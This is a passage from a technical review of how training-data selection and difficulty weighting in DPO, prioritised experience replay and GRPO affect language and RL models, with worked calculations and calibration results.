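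Gao and colleagues also scored pairs with copies of the model they would train, on data those copies had not seen, whereas Qi and colleagues used a separate model. This difference probably isn't enough to reverse the result, since Qi and colleagues got similar results with three different scoring models. They also kept far fewer pairs and started from a different model. Their paper includes a comparison with a method they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but it doesn't settle which rule is better, because they describe that method as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, not by validation loss, and it keeps only 10 per cent of the pairs.

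On balance, the evidence currently favours leaving out the wrongly ranked pairs. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also kept a tenth of UltraFeedback, but chose pairs with a large margin according to both an external reward model and the implicit reward. Their models scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on all the pairs, whereas the smallest-gap rule only equalled full training on UltraFeedback.

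Pairs on which the language model is undecided may still be worth prioritising. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, score each pair by the size of the external reward gap minus the size of the implicit one, ignoring both signs. A high score means the external reward model clearly prefers one answer and the language model does not yet. In one of their examples, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model favoured the right one by 5.5. A score that kept the signs would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and would put this labelling error near the top. Ignoring the signs gives 0.7, which is below average.

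Using the sign of the gap m to select pairs also affects whether selection distorts what the model learns. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of m but not its size, so selection by signed gap depends on the labels, while selection by absolute gap depends only on the inputs. When annotators disagree about similar pairs, keeping only low-loss pairs therefore makes the model overconfident in the majority view, and keeping only high-loss pairs can make it favour the minority view. Selection by absolute gap keeps the proportion of labels supporting each view roughly unchanged.

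Deng and colleagues derive a related result for external rewards. Random errors in the rewards that determine the labels shrink the learned reward differences, and selecting pairs with large observed margins inflates them. Deng and colleagues present the inflation as a useful correction for the shrinkage, but the two effects need not be equal.

### Turning down the built-in weight

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps every pair but changes the loss. It builds on earlier evidence that DPO rarely corrects wrongly ranked pairs, despite the weight it gives them. FocalPO multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ, where p = σ(m) is the probability the model gives to the correct order. This reduces the weight on wrongly ranked pairs, the reverse of focal loss, which uses (1 − p)^γ to emphasise hard examples.

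The change is small at their setting of γ = 0.05. Their gradient formula gives a weight of

(1 − p) · p^γ · (1 + γ · ln p)

which lowers pair B's weight from 0.88 to 0.71 and leaves pair A's at 0.05. A pair with a margin of −10 drops from almost 1 to 0.30. Liu and colleagues describe the weight as highest for margins near zero, but the formula puts the peak at about −2.2. FocalPO therefore still favours wrongly ranked pairs and mainly restrains the worst of them.

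On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.7 per cent with FocalPO, compared with 48.2 per cent with DPO. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 22.5 and 20.6 per cent. Giving more weight to wrongly ranked pairs, with the factor (1 − p)^γ, produced worse results than plain DPO. That test used γ = 1, twenty times the exponent in the main method, so it shows that strong extra weighting is harmful but gives little evidence about mild extra weighting.

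FocalPO should sharpen preferences slightly. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer one response, DPO with enough data learns a probability of 0.70, while FocalPO's loss is lowest near 0.72. *DA-DPO* (2026) instead adjusts β to each pair's difficulty, to reduce overfitting on easy pairs. It aims to reduce hallucinations in models that handle images as well as text.

### Confidence after preference training

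Win rate does not measure whether a model's confidence is reliable. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in four open models, three trained with DPO and one with RLHF. They used multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the chosen option letter as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) was between 14.2 and 20.1 per cent on a mixture of three question sets, and between 8.5 and 13.3 per cent on a fourth. They report that pretrained models are usually well calibrated and that preference training makes them overconfident.

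These figures don't represent aligned models in general, because Xiao and colleagues chose the four models partly for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's own version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was fairly well calibrated in their tests.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. This can happen in DPO because most pairs carry a single label, so training can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin between the two responses, even where annotators would disagree. They argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. Their calibration results fit this explanation but do not test it against others.

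A more controlled comparison gave a mixed result. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on data from seven tasks. For tasks with fixed options, they measured confidence from the options' probabilities. For the rest, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.806 |
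| After DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% | 0.785 |
| After supervised fine-tuning instead | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.879 |

DPO lowered ECE by 4.6 points, but accuracy also rose by 3.1 points. For an overconfident model, the accuracy gain alone could account for about two-thirds of the drop in ECE. Confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on school mathematics problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was badly calibrated, so the experiment doesn't show what DPO does to a well-calibrated one.

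No published study appears to have measured calibration while varying the share of difficult pairs. The closest is by Gao and colleagues, who report that a model trained with Selective DPO gives its own responses a higher probability than one trained with DPO. They call this higher confidence and suggest that it means fewer hallucinations, but a model can also become more certain of its wrong answers. If preference collapse spreads to factual questions, discarding high-loss pairs should increase overconfidence, because it removes the disagreement that keeps margins small. Favouring those pairs might reduce overconfidence, but the model would also learn more wrong labels.

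Filtering could also affect honesty directly. Suppose most preferred responses in a dataset are confident answers, and in a few pairs the preferred response admits that it doesn't know. A model trained on the rest of the data would tend to rank those few pairs wrongly, so a filter on validation loss would discard them. Anyone using such a filter should read a sample of what it removes and keep the pairs that reward justified admissions of ignorance.

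A direct test would train copies of one model on equal numbers of pairs, varying the share of difficult pairs from none to all across the copies. It would need separate runs for pairs the model scores about equally and pairs it ranks wrongly, with checked labels in both. Measuring accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and AUROC before and after each run would show whether difficulty itself changes confidence. The test should also record how far each copy moved from the reference model, since a copy that has barely changed will keep most of its original calibration whichever pairs it trained on.

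## Prioritised replay in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts, receives rewards and learns which actions bring more of them. There are no labelled answers, but many agents predict how much reward will follow each action. Prioritised replay trains these agents most often on the experiences where their predictions were most wrong, much as other priority rules favour high-loss examples. Like confidence, these predictions can be too high or too low. If the only reward is 1 for eventual success and later rewards count as much as immediate ones, the ideal prediction is the probability of success.

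### The replay buffer and the temporal-difference error

A replay buffer stores an agent's experience so that training can use it more than once. Each entry, called a transition, records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen, kept its latest million transitions. It sampled them uniformly at random and replayed each one eight times on average.

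DQN learns a value estimate Q(s, a), its prediction of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The temporal-difference (TD) error compares that estimate with what happened one step later:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent values an action at 0.4, receives a reward of 0.5 and reaches a state where it values the best action at 1.0. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.4, so the TD error is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0. Part of the target is an estimate, and learning from such a target is called bootstrapping. DQN calculates the estimated part with a target network, an older copy of its own network.

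### How prioritised experience replay works

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replaced uniform sampling with the following procedure:

1. Store each new transition with the highest priority seen so far, so that training soon uses it.
2. Draw transition i with probability P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α, where the priority p_i is the size of its TD error plus a small constant. The exponent α sets how strongly priority matters, and α = 0 gives uniform sampling.
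3. Multiply the update by the importance weight w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions, and divide by the largest such weight. With β = 0 there is no correction, and with β = 1 it is complete.
4. Replace the transition's priority with its new TD error. Transitions that were not drawn keep their old priorities, which may be out of date.

Schaul and colleagues used α = 0.6 for this version and raised β from 0.4 to 1 during training. Here is the calculation for an invented buffer of four transitions, ignoring the small constant:

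| Transition | TD error | Priority^0.6 | Chance of being drawn | Weight, β = 0.4 | Weight, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 45% | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.66 | 30% | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.38 | 17% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.17 | 8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training draws A about six times as often as D. With β = 1, each draw of A counts about a sixth as much as a draw of D, so the two have equal influence on average. A still gets many small updates instead of a few large ones, which can make learning steadier.

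### From the Atari result to mixed evidence

Prioritised replay improved DQN's score on 41 of 49 Atari games and raised its median from 48 to 106 per cent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100. That early version used no importance weights and instead reduced α from 0.5 to 0 during training, so it ended with uniform sampling. The procedure above raised the median of Double DQN, a stronger agent, from 111 to 128 per cent over 57 games. Each score came from a single training run.

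Prioritised replay did not help on every kind of task. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (2019) found little benefit from it on DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional environments, and went back to uniform replay. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, tested it on simulated robots. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, it lowered a standard agent's score from 6,437 to 5,629. Prioritised replay with a better-matched loss reached 7,856, but uniform sampling with an equivalent loss reached 8,266, so the gain came from the loss, not the sampling. However, uniform sampling with that loss did worse than the original prioritised replay on six of ten Atari games.

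*Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson et al., 2024) tested prioritised replay on a task meant to favour it. The task was a chain of 50 states with a single reward at the far end, where replaying surprising transitions should quickly carry information about the reward back to earlier states. Prioritising sped up learning when the agent only had to predict rewards under a fixed policy. When the agent also had to choose its actions, no prioritised version consistently beat uniform replay, either on the chain or on four standard control problems.

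### Why random rewards distort the prediction

A TD error can stay large because the reward is random, even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose a game ends with a coin flip that pays 1 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The correct value before the flip is 0.2. An agent that has learned this value still gets an error of 0.8 after each win and −0.2 after each loss, so prioritised replay keeps replaying the flips.

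It also returns to the wins more than the losses. In a buffer of 20 wins and 80 losses, sampling in proportion to the error (α = 1) would draw wins half the time, because 20 × 0.8 equals 80 × 0.2. Without importance weights, that pushes the estimate above 0.2. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that prioritised replay with squared error has the same average effect as uniform sampling with the loss |δ|^(2 + α − αβ), provided the priorities are current. The mean minimises this loss for every reward distribution only when the power is 2. For the coin, the minimum falls at these values:

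| Setting | Power | Estimated value of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, or any α with β = 1 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 2.36 | 0.27 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0 | 2.60 | 0.30 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

This is the same flattening that label-dependent priority causes in a classifier, with α in place of γ. A coin that paid out 80 per cent of the time would get a value of 0.67 in the last row. The agent therefore becomes too optimistic about rare rewards and too pessimistic about rare setbacks. This can change its choices. An agent trained with α = 0.6 and no correction would value the first coin at 0.30 and choose it over a certain 0.25.

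The skew can reverse direction when errors are large. DQN's loss grows in proportion to the error once the error exceeds 1, and prioritising makes the loss effectively grow as the error raised to a power between 1 and 2. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this moves the estimate from the mean towards the median, which is zero for a rare large prize. Full correction (β = 1) doesn't restore the mean in this case. Where full correction does restore it, β usually reaches 1 only at the end of training, so value estimates from earlier checkpoints may still be skewed.

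Prioritised replay can inflate value estimates even when rewards aren't random. In Panahi and colleagues' chain, a simplified version of the method without importance weights overestimated values early in training. They attribute this to replaying the rewarding final step so often that the neural network raised its estimates for nearby states too. In their account, bootstrapping then passed those estimates further back along the chain. Updating the target network less often reduced the overestimation, and it did not occur with the full procedure, which includes importance weights.

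### Replacing raw error with uncertainty

Several newer methods try to separate what an agent can still learn from randomness that it cannot remove. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, trained a network with ten outputs, each predicting a whole distribution of future rewards. They set the priority to

½ · ln(1 + E/A)

where A estimates the irreducible randomness from the spread of the averaged prediction. E estimates the reducible part by adding the disagreement among the outputs to the squared distance between their average and the observed target. If E is 0.04, the priority is 0.80 when A is 0.01 but only 0.02 when A is 1.

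The first test of the rule used five options with the same average reward but different amounts of noise. Prioritising by raw TD error replayed the noisiest option too often. The new rule gave more accurate estimates of the average reward, about as accurate as prioritising by the true error, which isn't available to a real agent. On 57 Atari games, with three runs per game, an agent using the rule had a higher median score than an otherwise identical agent that used TD error. This comparison measured scores, so it doesn't show whether the value estimates became more accurate. The ten outputs made each training iteration about 12 per cent slower on a graphics processor.

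The new priority still depends on the observed reward. For an agent that has learned the first coin exactly, A is 0.16. E is 0.64 after a win and 0.04 after a loss, which gives priorities of 0.80 after a win and 0.11 after a loss. That is a ratio of about seven to one, compared with four to one for raw error. The rule can reduce the time spent on very noisy situations, but it still needs importance weights to keep the average correct.

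Panahi and colleagues had already tested an input-only alternative, which learns to predict the average TD error for each state and action and uses that as the priority. Once the agent has learned a coin's value, the average error is zero, so the coin is no longer prioritised. The method coped better with noisy rewards than the simplified version and collapsed less often on one control problem, but overall it did no better than uniform replay. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that prioritising disappoints. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) suggests another reason, which is that in continuous control, small changes in what the agent observes can cause large swings in its value estimates, even for transitions it has learned well. It proposes novelty and surprise as steadier signals.

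### Half-solved problems for language models

Language models trained to reason by reinforcement learning usually receive one reward for a complete answer, such as 1 if correct and 0 if not. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the original scheme to this setting. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) instead ranks whole problems, because common training methods such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) don't calculate TD errors.

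GRPO samples several answers to a problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If six of eight answers are right, the success rate p is 0.75, so each right answer scores +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. The average squared score is p(1 − p), here 0.19. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, prove under simplifying assumptions that the expected squared size of the gradient is also proportional to p(1 − p). Fatemi uses this quantity as the priority:

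| Correct answers out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Failure rate 1 − p, for comparison | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |

The priority is highest for problems the model solves half the time, whereas a rule based on failure would favour the hardest problems. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) is closer to a failure-based rule, since its priority rises when an answer fails. It also keeps the highest priority ever recorded for each prompt, even after the model has learned to answer it.

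Fatemi's rule is input-only if the input is the problem and the outcome is whether a particular answer is right. The priority comes from earlier attempts. Once the rule selects a problem, the model writes new answers and trains on all of them, so selection doesn't change the proportion of right answers to that problem. Swapping right and wrong would not change the priority either. (Fatemi adds a tiny bonus when at least half the answers are right, mainly to break ties.)

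Sampling problems in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, depends on a correct answer key. If the key is wrong, the model will usually score zero and the problem will lose its priority, whereas a rule that prioritised failed problems would keep selecting it. Selection can also shift confidence if the model can't distinguish easier problems from harder ones. Suppose it can't tell apart two equally common kinds of problem, and it solves 90 per cent of one and 50 per cent of the other. Its average success rate is 0.70 across all problems but 0.61 across the sampled ones. Confidence fitted to the sampled problems would therefore be too low for the full set.

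Problems with a priority of zero would normally never come up again, so Fatemi moves fully solved and fully unsolved problems into two separate pools and retests a few at intervals. To guard against forgetting, a solved problem returns to training if the model starts to fail on it. Unsolved problems get another chance as the model improves, and return to training if it gets at least one answer right.

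In a small experiment, Fatemi trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, for 250 steps on 1,000 mathematics problems, with four problems per step and eight answers to each. Accuracy on two mathematics tests was almost always higher than with uniform sampling, but it fluctuated and levelled off as training continued. No problem reached the solved pool. Training never used more than 600 of the 1,000 problems, because unseen problems started with a priority of 0.2, which placed them behind any problem with three to five right answers out of eight. Fatemi didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, and didn't measure calibration, without which the results can't show how prioritisation affects the model's confidence.

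### Faster learning, similar accuracy

Related methods also aim for medium difficulty. Sun and colleagues test the model on 256 reference questions, predict the difficulty of the others from their similarity to these, and favour those with a predicted success rate near 0.5. Combined with reusing recent answers, this cut the time needed to match ordinary GRPO by 23 to 62 per cent. *HEAPA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) samples near the boundary between easier and harder problems, and has the model write new problems as it improves.

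Faster learning may not lead to much higher final accuracy. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of finding problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solves about half the time. Training on randomly selected problems gave 67.4 per cent accuracy on a mathematics test, and the six selection methods gave 67.9 to 69.8 per cent. The existing methods misjudged the model's failure rate by more than 0.25 on average, and after about 40 training steps their errors grew as the model changed. Many of the problems they selected were therefore much easier or harder than intended. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to past answers that the current model is still likely to produce. They also keep some easy and hard problems in training.

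*Beyond Normalization* (2026) is more closely related to calibration. It trains an estimate of the model's success rate on each problem, then replays the problems where that estimate was furthest from the observed rate. The paper argues that this makes the estimates better calibrated. However, these estimates guide training and are not the confidence the model reports to a user. The replay buffer also holds only correct answers, so replay favours successes, unlike Fatemi's rule.

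If a model was trained on problems it solves about half the time, a test of its confidence should also include problems it almost always or almost never solves. Its confidence on these should be close to one or zero, and it has had the least recent training on them.

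## Weighting hard problems when a language model is rewarded for correct answers

After a selection rule chooses the problems, the training algorithm determines how much each one changes the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) contains a difficulty weight that is easy to overlook, and some researchers have deliberately added others. The reward and the way GRPO rescales it also affect the model's confidence, so a change in calibration may be unrelated to hard problems.

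### How GRPO turns marks into updates

After comparing each answer's mark with the group's average, the standard form of GRPO divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's marks. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update from one problem equals σ times the difference between the average gradient of its right answers and the average gradient of its wrong answers. If training skips the division by σ, the multiplier is σ², which Fatemi's replay method uses as its priority. The table shows the figures for groups of eight.

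| Right answers out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each right answer | n/a | 2.65 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | 0 | −0.38 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.65 | n/a |
| Multiplier with division (σ) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Multiplier without division (σ²) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0 |

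Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by σ. DAPO, another variant, replaces groups in which σ is zero, since the model learns nothing from them.

### The difficulty weight in the division

The multiplier is largest for half-solved problems with or without the division. Going from four right answers out of eight to one reduces it by 56 per cent without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, but by only 34 per cent with it, as in GRPO. GRPO therefore gives relatively more influence than Dr. GRPO to very hard and very easy problems.

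If the groups are very large, training without the division maximises the average success rate p. With the division, it maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), so each unit of improvement in p has the weight

w(p) = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

This weight is about 4.6 at a success rate of 5 per cent, 2 at 50 per cent and 4.6 again at 95 per cent. Raising a problem's success rate from 5 to 10 per cent therefore counts 1.9 times as much as raising it from 50 to 55 per cent. Problems the model solves about half the time still get the largest updates because their success rates are easier to change.

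The group sizes used in practice weaken the effect. If the model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong 66 per cent of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that the average update on such a problem is only 54 per cent of what the large-group formula predicts, compared with 93 per cent for a problem the model solves half the time. That reduces the two problems' weights from 4.6 and 2 to about 2.5 and 1.9.

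They also applied the formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. Assuming large groups, problems solved less than 10 or more than 90 per cent of the time would account for 13.9 per cent of the total update without the division and 24.7 per cent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3 and 17.0 per cent. After 150 steps, the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start had an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. However, the simulation gave each problem its own parameter, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every problem.

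The division changes which problems the model learns first, but both objectives are highest when the model always solves every problem. Similarly, in the theory for networks that fit every label, positive weights changed how fast the networks learned but not the solution they reached.

### F-GRPO and DARO

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) adapts focal loss to this kind of training. It multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct answers in the group. This factor is the same for every answer in a group, whereas focal loss weights each label by its own probability. The table compares the weight per unit of improvement for large groups.

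| True success rate | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without division (Dr. GRPO) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GRPO | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| F-GRPO, γ = 1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

F-GRPO barely changes the weight on the hardest problems and removes the extra weight on the easiest. Plyusov and colleagues recommend trying γ = 0.5 first. At that setting, the largest updates come from problems the model solves a third of the time.

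They aim to preserve rare correct solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and a tenth of its right answers use an unusual method. A group of eight answers has a 66 per cent chance of including both right and wrong answers but none that uses the unusual method. The update then favours the common methods and can make the unusual one rarer. The chance is lower for groups of two (45 per cent), because the answers are often all right or all wrong, and for groups of 32 (19 per cent), because they usually include the unusual method.

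*DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) learns the weights during training instead. It groups problems into difficulty levels by the share of right answers and gives each level its own weight w, which training adjusts to minimise w × L − ln w, where L is that level's loss. The minimum is at w = 1/L, so a level with a loss of 0.2 gets a weight of 5 and one with a loss of 0.05 gets 20. This evens out the influence of different levels without always favouring hard problems. On three models, average accuracy on mathematics tests was 0.5 to 2.4 points higher than with DAPO.

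Plyusov and colleagues compared several of these methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using groups of eight. "One try" is the chance that a single answer is right, and "256 tries" is the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Mathematics: one try | Mathematics: 256 tries | Other tasks: one try | Other tasks: 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
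| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 57.9 |
| DARO | 37.3 | 69.4 | 18.8 | 63.3 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 |

The lower learning rate matched F-GRPO's smaller average advantages. It accounted for 5.1 points of F-GRPO's 6.2-point gain in success rate over 256 tries on mathematics, but only 2.0 points of the 7.4-point gain on other tasks. The difficulty weight therefore seems to matter more on tasks outside the training subject. F-GRPO also raised this success rate in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms.

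None of these figures measures calibration. A model that gives the same wrong answer 255 times and the right one once counts as solving the problem in 256 tries, but if confidence is measured by agreement between samples, the model is almost certain of the wrong answer.

F-GRPO could also bias a model's stated confidence if the same training run taught the model to report it. The method calculates each group's weight from the same answers it then weights, so groups that happen to contain more wrong answers count more. With γ = 1, groups of eight and the focal factor as the only weight, a true success rate of 80 per cent would appear as 70 per cent in the weighted data. Calculating the factor from earlier attempts, as Fatemi's replay method does, would avoid this bias.

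### Confidence under a correctness reward

A model's confidence can rise without any added difficulty weight. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a school competition. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

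The paper defines confidence as the product of the answer's token probabilities. Over a long worked solution, a product of 0.88 would require near-certainty about almost every token, so the trend is more informative than the exact values. The run also used GRPO with division by the standard deviation of rewards, which gives questions different weights depending on their difficulty, so the effect of the reward can't be separated from the effect of this weighting.

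There is good reason to expect the reward to contribute to overconfidence, because it makes right answers more probable without requiring the model to keep any doubt about them. A model earns the same reward whether it puts all its probability on one correct answer or divides it among several, although Ma and colleagues argue that the best possible model would do the first unless a term encouraging variety were added. But the reward does nothing to preserve variety, and a model that has become very sure of its answers to training problems may be just as sure of wrong answers to new ones.

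The incentive is different for verbalised confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse rewards that can depend on both correctness and stated confidence in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Under a correctness-only reward, an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.6 on average whether the model says it is 10 or 99 per cent sure. The model therefore has no incentive to report its confidence honestly or to exaggerate it. If stated confidence rises under such a reward, the rise must be a side effect of other changes in the model.

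Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, since a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives this as a reason ordinary reinforcement learning often harms calibration and increases wrong answers in other subjects.

Comparisons between finished models are less conclusive. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning, or on the long reasoning of such a model, gave more false answers than their ordinary counterparts. But those models differ from their counterparts in more than the reward. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes the question as still under debate and cites evidence that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucinations, while either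 stage alone tends to increase them.

### The hallucination tax

The clearest evidence about the reward is that training with it can make models less willing to say that they don't know. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems with a reward for correct answers, then tested the models on questions with no valid answer. Training cut refusal rates by more than 80 per cent in some cases, and most of the models ended up refusing almost none of the unanswerable questions.

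To remedy this, they replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by altering real problems, for example by changing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" to a set of "some positive integers". Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Only that reply earned the reward on unanswerable problems, but on ordinary problems it earned nothing, the same as a wrong answer. The table compares results, in per cent, from ordinary training and from training with the 10 per cent mixture. AMC 2023 is another school competition.

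| Model | Refusals, unanswerable mathematics | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 57 → 47 |

The mixture worked well for the three larger models, but the smallest barely recovered. The drops in accuracy on AMC 2023 are uncertain because it has only 40 problems. On a test of 500 problems, accuracy fell by 3 points for Llama and stayed the same for the others. A refusal rate of 99 per cent on unanswerable factual questions is hard to interpret without the rate on answerable ones, and the tests with valid answers covered only mathematics.

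The reward may also encourage too many refusals on hard problems. Suppose the model assigns a 30 per cent probability to a problem being unanswerable, so that refusing earns 0.30 on average. Answering earns more than refusing if the model would solve an answerable version half the time (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), but less if it would solve it only 30 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). Giving hard problems more weight could therefore make the model refuse more or less readily, depending on how many of them have answers.

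Song and colleagues checked a sample of the altered problems and found that 87 per cent were correctly altered. Some of the others were still answerable, so the model was wrongly rewarded for refusing them. Mislabelled problems like these are likely to do more damage if a priority rule increases their weight.

Song and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Models can therefore stop refusing without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the likelier cause is the reward for answering. The remedy also works with GRPO. *Abstain-R1* (2026) added unanswerable questions to GRPO training and rewarded both refusing and explaining what was missing. It found that this training did more than using a larger model.

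### When dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, isolated the effect of the division in a different kind of task. Their models predicted the probability of an uncertain event, and the reward, a proper scoring rule, was the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. In one experiment, a very simple model learned the frequencies of events in 20 artificial categories. In the other, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a set of other genes in a cell.

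| Training | Artificial data: ECE | Artificial data: AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | Gene experiments: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost the same with every method. On the artificial data, GRPO pushed predictions to the most extreme values available, 1 and 99 per cent. The more likely outcome occurred 75 per cent of the time on average, so predicting it with 99 per cent confidence should give an ECE of about 0.24, which matches the measured value.

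A group of two predictions shows why. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model has guessed 0.6 and 0.8.

1. If the event happens, the guesses earn ln 0.6 = −0.51 and ln 0.8 = −0.22, so 0.8 is 0.14 above the group's average.
2. If it doesn't, they earn ln 0.4 = −0.92 and ln 0.2 = −1.61, so 0.8 is 0.35 below the average.
3. Without the division, the expected advantage of 0.8 is 0.7 × 0.144 − 0.3 × 0.347, or about −0.003. Training has almost no preference between the two guesses, which are equally far from the truth.
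4. With the division, 0.8 gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so training strongly favours it.

By the same calculation, 0.9 is then better than 0.8, and so on up to the highest value allowed. The scoring rule is proper because it adds an extra penalty for being confident and wrong, and the division removes that penalty.

The distortion arises within a single question, so it does not depend on hard prompts. The division gives more weight to the expected outcome and less to the surprising one. This label-dependent priority works in the opposite direction to a rule that favours high loss, so it sharpens confidence instead of flattening it. A weight that is the same for both outcomes, such as one based on earlier success rates, would leave the best prediction for each question unchanged.

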